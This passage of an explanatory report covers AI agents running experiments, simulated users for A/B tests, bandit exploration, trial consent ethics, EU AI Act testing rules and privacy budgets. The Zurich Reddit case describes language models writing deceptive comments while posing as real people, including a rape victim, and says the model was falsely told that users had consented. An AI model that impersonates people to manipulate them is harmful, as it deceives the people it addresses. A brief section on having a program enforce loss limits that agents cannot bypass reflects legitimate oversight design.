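| Share of the $2 million spent | 93% | 95% |
| Drivers found without experiments | 64% | 64% |
| Drivers found with $2 million | 65% | 60% |
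| Change in score from the $2 million | +0.13 | +0.07 |

About half of these experiments tested a real driver, far more than if the agents had chosen at random from the 2,941 proteins. But an experiment that confirms a protein the agent would have named anyway doesn't change its answer, so it has no value in the sense of the first section. Margolis and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors involved drivers the agents never identified as candidates.

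The clearest example comes from 15 databases, each with one protein that drives a disease mainly over several years and a harmless protein that tracks the same disease. No agent tested either protein in any of them, and only one of 405 runs named the driver. A knockdown could have detected the driver's effect, but a cell perturbation could not. A fault in the follow-up scans affected nine of the 15 databases, so the agents' judgment may not be the only reason for these failures.

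The two leading agents used experiments better when a driver and a harmless protein shared a genetic marker, so the existing data could not distinguish them. They tested the true driver in 14 of 24 such runs. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol knocked down both proteins, named only the one whose knockdown changed the outcomes, and scored 83.

The nine models' average score was 13.1 with no budget, 12.8 with $450,000 and 16.3 with $2 million. Much of the rise at $2 million can't be due to experimental evidence, because two of the weaker models that improved received only one and four experiments. Each combination of model and budget was run only once, so chance could also account for a difference of a few points.

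Agents usually read their experimental results. Of the 143 runs with at least one experiment, the agent referred to the results in later code in 124 and changed its conclusions in 84. Agents using smaller models still named 25 proteins whose knockdown had shown no effect. These results were easier to interpret than noisier ones would have been, because a knockdown in this simulation returns exactly zero for almost every protein that isn't a driver.

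In 16 of the 19 runs where the agent did not use its experimental results, it ordered an experiment and submitted its answer in the same turn, which ended the run before the result arrived. The test's design was partly responsible, because its instructions invited agents to revise provisional answers but the software treated the first valid answer as final.

### Simulated users and live tests

A company can use a language model to simulate its customers instead of running a trial. *AgentA/B* (2025) sent simulated shoppers through live web pages, and their behaviour changed in the same direction as real users' behaviour did in one large A/B test. The paper presents the method as a complement to tests with real users, not a replacement.

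Later work compared simulations with a larger number of real tests. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) wrote 935 customer profiles from anonymised shopping records and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play each customer and judge two designs. The simulation predicted the winning design in 75% of 20 past tests of click rates and 80% of 20 tests of subscriptions. They also cite an earlier system, SimAB, which was right in 67% of 47 tests. *SimGym* (2026) reports that its simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 77% of changes to 50 online shops, with a correlation of 0.55 between simulated and real effects.

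Taken at face value, such forecasts would be very useful to the clinics. With a prior of 0.4 for the reminder schedule, a forecast that is right 75% of the time is worth 0.4 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.25 × 8 = 1.8. The clinics' own trial had a net gain of only 1.48 because it took a year. At SimAB's 67% accuracy, the forecast would be worth 1.1.

Accuracy is likely to be lower in practice. Benomar and colleagues started with more than 90 tests and kept the 40 with a fairly clear result. They also compared several ways of asking the question on those same 40 tests. Showing both designs together and asking for ratings gave the figures above, but showing each design separately gave 40% to 45%, no better than guessing. With 20 tests of each kind, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

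The results also depend on the profiles. *SimGym* reports that removing the description of the buyer and leaving only the shopping goal lowered agreement from 77% to 44%. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which describes simulations for twelve industry projects, found that changing the attributes of the simulated people changed the size of the effects. A clinic without detailed records of how its patients respond to messages would have to guess at these attributes.

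Adding simulated people doesn't remove errors they all share, such as overestimating how many patients read text messages. Benomar and colleagues could halve the cost of their simulation by using fewer profiles, with no measurable loss of quality.

A simulation is easier to justify as a screen before a real trial. An unfavourable forecast with 75% accuracy would lower the probability that the schedule works from 0.40 to 0.18. A real trial would then be worth about 0.15, less than the 0.3 it costs to set up, so the clinics could drop the schedule and test something else. Screening will also discard some good ideas, which is a serious loss if effects have fat tails, as they do at Bing.

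Agents have also begun to take part in live tests. *A/B Agent* (2026) compared an agent's strategies with those of human experts in recommendation systems, using 10% of production traffic in each round and an equally large control group. In offline ratings of qualities such as feasibility and novelty, the agent's strategies scored 21% higher than those of the best language model working alone, but these ratings don't measure how users responded. According to destinationCRM's *Amplitude Introduces Agentic AI Analytics*, which gives no results, the software company Amplitude sells an agent that designs and launches web experiments and makes rollout decisions with a person involved.

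### Dividing the work between the model and a procedure

An organisation can let the model decide everything, or let it propose candidates while a statistical procedure divides the units among them and enforces the limits. The bandit studies support leaving allocation to the procedure. A model that explored badly performed close to UCB when it was forced to try every option once, and restarting the search helped models up to GPT-5. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites work by Arumugam and Griffiths in which a model carrying out a classical exploration algorithm did substantially better than one exploring from the prompt alone.

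In Wellocate, Karim and Keon trained a small program by reinforcement learning, and it picked better candidates on the generated set than all five language models. The program almost never re-tested its best candidates, so it had not learned when to confirm a result.

The work of analysis can be divided in the same way. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that chooses which analyses to run and in what order, while ordinary code calculates every number it reports. This prevents the model from making arithmetic errors or inventing p-values, though it can still choose an unsuitable analysis.

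The case for outside enforcement is strongest for loss budgets. Gemma2 often calculated the right action and then took another, and a model could likewise calculate a limit on group size correctly and then exceed it. A separate program can refuse any assignment that would exceed the limit, provided the agent can't alter or bypass that program. The exploration studies above didn't give agents a loss budget, so their evidence on this point is only indirect.

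In Wellocate, a simple statistical model suggested better candidates than most of the language models did, which weakens the case for having the language model propose them. But the scrambled letters kept the language models from using any knowledge they might have had about proteins. An agent that designs reminders for clinics can draw on what people have written about missed appointments, unlike a table of letter scores. Neither Wellocate nor DrugTargetWorld can show how much this knowledge improves the candidates, since both hide the names.

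The best argument for giving the model more control is that someone must define the problem before a procedure can solve it. In DrugTargetWorld, agents had to work out how to measure the disease from raw scans, and most of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from doing this better. They also had to identify which proteins the data could not distinguish. A bandit algorithm can divide units among the candidates on its list, but it can't detect that a candidate is missing or that the chosen outcome will appear too late to measure.

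A mixed design could therefore let the model suggest candidates, outcomes and doubts, and leave the trial sizes, loss limits and stopping rule to a program. The program could also reject a final answer while results are pending, which would have prevented most of the ignored results in DrugTargetWorld. The program would need priors from past trials where these exist, because priors supplied by the model could lead it to assign more units to candidates with attractive names.

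A direct comparison of the two designs on the same problems, with the same model and budget, is still missing. It would have to be fairly large. With 20 databases, the gap of 4.6 points between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 9.5. If the results varied as much in a comparison of the two designs, it would need about 40 databases for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

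## The people who are exposed to trials

The people in a trial bear its risk, but most of the people who gain from its results are outside it. The reminder trial in the first section put 5% of patients on the new schedule for a year, with an expected loss of 8 appointments among them. After the delay, the information was worth 1,790 appointments, spread across all patients over the next four years. If the same people are still patients then, the 5% who took part get about 90 of these appointments, so they can expect to gain from the trial. The other 95% get about 1,700 without taking any risk.

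The balance between loss and benefit is worse for participants who don't stay to use what the trial finds. Someone with a severe disease may die before the trial ends, and a website visitor may never return. These participants bear the whole loss from the trial, while only other people benefit from its findings.

A portfolio can spread this burden or concentrate it. Twenty trials that each need 5% of patients could include every patient exactly once. If the system draws each group independently, about 36% of patients are in no trial and about 7.5% are in three or more. If staff recruit whoever is easiest to reach, the same 5% could be in all twenty. The advice to recruit patients for small pilots from a single group, often the cheapest, makes this more likely.

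### When one group's data harms another

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats the burden of trials as an externality, the economists' term for a side effect that one party has on another. The current user would always prefer the option that looks best now. A system that tries something else does so only to benefit future users, who in effect impose a loss on the current one.

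Groups can impose losses on each other too. In Raghavan and colleagues' example, a navigation system sends drivers over one of two bridges when it is unclear which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. In the minority, one in twenty drivers can use either bridge and the rest can reach only the bottom one, so 2,500 in every million drivers have a choice.

The system uses LinUCB, a form of the UCB method for decisions that depend on the situation. Its uncertainty bonus shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trips over a bridge.

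| Drivers who use the system | Trips over the top bridge | Trips over the bottom bridge | Where it sends drivers who have a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | About 950,000 | About 50,000 | Bottom |
| The minority alone | At most 2,500 | At least 47,500 | Top |

If the top bridge is faster, the majority's presence makes the 2,500 minority drivers worse off. The majority's many trips leave little to learn about the top bridge, so the system sends drivers over the bottom one to learn more about it. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps the minority. With T drivers in total, the minority's regret grows with √T in the first case and stays below a fixed limit in the second.

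No algorithm can do well in both cases. The bridges differ by only 1/√T, too little to detect reliably from T trips. Raghavan and colleagues proved that if each bridge is equally likely to be the faster one, every algorithm, including those that ignore the majority's data, has expected regret of at least order √T.

The harm in the example is small. With a million drivers, the gap is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so sending all 2,500 the wrong way loses 2.5 in total. The theorem is more useful as a warning against checking a system only by its overall average, which would hide this loss because it falls entirely on 0.25% of drivers.

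A greedy system never explores on purpose, so it doesn't experiment on the current user. It can get stuck on an inferior option, but Raghavan and colleagues found that it does well when cases vary enough. In their model, an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, the weights are unknown, and every feature varies slightly at random. The system's ordinary choices then reveal the weights. Up to logarithmic factors, the greedy system matches the best possible algorithm on average, and its regret grows no faster than the cube root of the number of users. The harm to the minority also almost disappears.

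The bridges lack this variation, because a trip over one gives no information about the other. A new medicine lacks it too, because no patient already receives a little of it by chance. The result is more relevant to small changes in an existing service, such as sending a reminder at a different hour.

### Objections to comparing two acceptable policies

People may object to a trial even when they would accept either of the policies it compares. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) examined this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*. Each participant typically read about a decision-maker who gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or randomly assigned people to A or B to see which worked better. In one story, a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist could print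 it on their badges or hang it up as a poster.

Participants often rated the decision to compare the two policies as inappropriate, although other participants found both policies acceptable. The pattern appeared in nine subject areas and was just as strong among relevant professionals. It also persisted when all three versions of the story treated people unequally and at random, so a dislike of unequal treatment can't fully explain it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls this the "A/B illusion".

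Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn objected that averaging alone can create this pattern. Suppose half the participants rate the badge 5 and the poster 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates the trial the same as the policy they like less, the trial averages 2, although nobody dislikes experiments as such. In their own studies of company experiments, people accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it, and they rated an experiment with an unacceptable policy no worse than that policy.

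Patrick Heck and colleagues, including Meyer, responded in 2020 with studies in which the same people rated both policies and the trial. Many still rated the trial below the policy they liked less. In 2023, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that the aversion did not appear to generalise, and Burcak Bas and colleagues replied that the evidence did not support this conclusion. Some people clearly object to comparing acceptable policies, but how many do seems to depend on the scenario.

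Meyer's results suggest that avoiding a trial doesn't avoid experimenting. *Terracotta*, a paper about software for classroom research, points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class runs an uncontrolled experiment. The pupils face the same risk of inferior teaching as they would in a trial, and the teacher can't tell whether any improvement came from the method or from that year's pupils. If the clinics adopted the new schedule everywhere without a trial, they would expose twenty times as many patients to it in the first year as a trial would, and they would have no comparison group.

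This is a good argument against untested adoption, but it doesn't show that anyone has agreed to a trial. Patients may let a clinic make routine decisions for them because they expect it to choose what it thinks is best. Assigning them at random, partly to benefit others, is a different use of that trust. If it was already wrong to adopt the schedule without asking patients, running a trial without asking them is wrong in the same way, though less seriously.

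Trials without consent are nevertheless common. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, people in A/B tests on social media platforms are not asked for consent and rarely know about the test. Much the same is true of political scientists' field experiments, according to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, which traces them back to a study of voter turnout in Chicago in the 1920s. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarises Stéphane Baele's 2013 list of ethical problems in development trials, which connects missing consent to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The list also includes the question of who is accountable to participants when a trial harms them.

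Asking for consent can make a trial less informative, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people who know about the test may behave differently. When telling participants beforehand would spoil the result, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests telling them afterwards. They can then complain or withdraw their data, but it is too late for them to choose whether to take part.

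### Facebook in 2012 and Reddit in 2024

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, or some that contained negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations.

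Facebook did not ask these users for permission. The paper described their acceptance of the company's data use policy as informed consent, but critics found that the policy had not mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell University decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because the university's researchers had seen only the results, not the users' data. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, did not retract the paper but published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. In October 2014, Facebook announced stricter internal review of research.

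The second case also involved deception. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as ordinary people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In one version, the researchers first used a model to guess the member's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. They reported in a draft that the comments persuaded members several times as often as human comments did.

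No member had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators learned of the study only after it had ended, and told members in April 2025. The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. The researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal action.

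The point about untested adoption gives Facebook a partial defence. Its software already chose which posts people saw, and the company routinely changed the rules for choosing them without measuring the effect on mood. The Zurich researchers did not have this defence, because the forum had no accepted practice of posting invented life stories for them to evaluate. In both cases, an ethics body reviewed the plan or declined to, and the people concerned had no say. The Zurich study also reached people nobody had assigned to it, since anyone reading a Reddit thread could see the comments.

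### Consent and reversal under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems on real people. These include systems that rank job applicants or decide who gets a place at a school. Most A/B tests of websites are outside these rules. Article 60 covers tests done before a system goes on the market and outside a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled setting that authorities supervise.

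The European Commission's *Recital 141*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the testing rules, lists the main conditions:

- Participants must give informed consent. The exception is law enforcement, where asking would make the test impossible.
- The provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and, with limited exceptions, register the test in an EU database.
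- The test must have a time limit, competent staff must oversee it, and vulnerable people need additional protection.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- The provider must delete the personal data of anyone who withdraws consent.

The European Union's *Article 61* requires consent to be freely given. Participants may leave without giving a reason, and according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must tell them how to have a decision reversed or disregarded. The consent must be dated, and the participant gets a copy.

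A wrong decision cannot always be fully reversed. If a test system wrongly rejects a student, the school can cancel the decision, but she may already have accepted a place elsewhere. In the terms used earlier, the decision is compensable at best. A safer design would let staff make the actual decisions and only record what the system would have decided. This measures how often the system and the staff disagree, but not how the students rejected by the staff would have done if admitted.

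In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed both the scope of the testing rules and many of the Act's dates.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 60 and 61, on testing and consent | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems by use, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

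The amendments postpone the high-risk duties but leave the date for testing and consent unchanged. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the extended testing rules. Article 60 now also covers AI in a first group of regulated products. A new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of AI in a second group, which now includes machinery, under national frameworks with an agreed testing plan.

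For sixteen months, until December 2027, the Act may be stricter about testing an admissions system than about adopting one untested. Until then, a company can put such a system on the market without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, though data protection law still applies. If it tests the system first, it needs a plan and everyone's consent. It is uncertain how strictly the Act treats trials in this period, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

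### Privacy loss across a portfolio

Consent forms usually cover one trial at a time, but information about a person can leak from several. Suppose the clinics run trials on their booking page to find which banner works best for patients with diabetes and which works best for everyone else. An advertising tracker on the page has no access to medical records, but it can record which banner each patient is shown. If the page always shows each group its best banner, the tracker's operator can soon work out who has diabetes.

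Random choices blur this signal. Ponte and Ferecatu (2026), in *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation*, measure the protection with *differential privacy*, a standard that limits how much a system's output can reveal about any one person. With K options, the page shows one at random with probability

K/(K − 1 + e^ξ)

and otherwise shows the option that looks best for the patient's group. The banner can then multiply the tracker's odds that the patient belongs to a given group by at most e^ξ. With two banners and ξ = 1, the page chooses at random 54% of the time. It therefore shows the best-looking banner 73% of the time and the other 27%, a ratio of about 2.7, which is e.

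Each visitor takes part in an experiment only once, so the experiment's privacy budget is the largest ξ it gives to any visitor. The budgets add up for anyone who takes part in several experiments. The table shows how far a tracker's belief could rise from 20% if every experiment had a budget of 0.5.

| Experiments the patient joins | Total budget | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 29% |
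| 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 6 | 3 | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 97% |

Each experiment here reveals little, so a reviewer who approves them one by one will miss the combined risk, as with loss budgets. Ponte and Ferecatu propose a limit for the whole firm, which it divides among its experiments. A larger budget reduces an experiment's regret by letting it use its best option more often. The firm should move budget to the experiments where this helps most, until a small increase would help each equally. In simulations based on 78 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS, this method often earned substantially more clicks than an equal split, with the largest advantage at total budgets of about 5 to 20.

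Those totals give weak protection to someone who joins every experiment. A total of 10 would let the tracker's belief rise from 20% to 99.98%. Ponte and Ferecatu reply that the limit describes the worst case and that most customers see only some of the experiments. With an equal split, the tracker's belief about a customer in 8 of the 78 experiments would rise to at most about 41%. But the better allocation gives some experiments more of the budget, and a customer who joined those could come much closer to the limit. To set the limit per person, the firm would need to know which experiments share visitors.

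The framework also covers only what the display reveals. The tracker would learn more from a click on the diabetes banner, and the firm's own records remain as detailed as before.

Later visitors face more privacy risk than early visitors but less risk of inferior treatment. Early choices are more random, so they are worse for visitors but reveal less about them. An ordinary A/B test is the extreme case. A tracker can learn nothing about a person's group from the test's random assignments, but once the firm gives each group its best option, the privacy loss has no limit.
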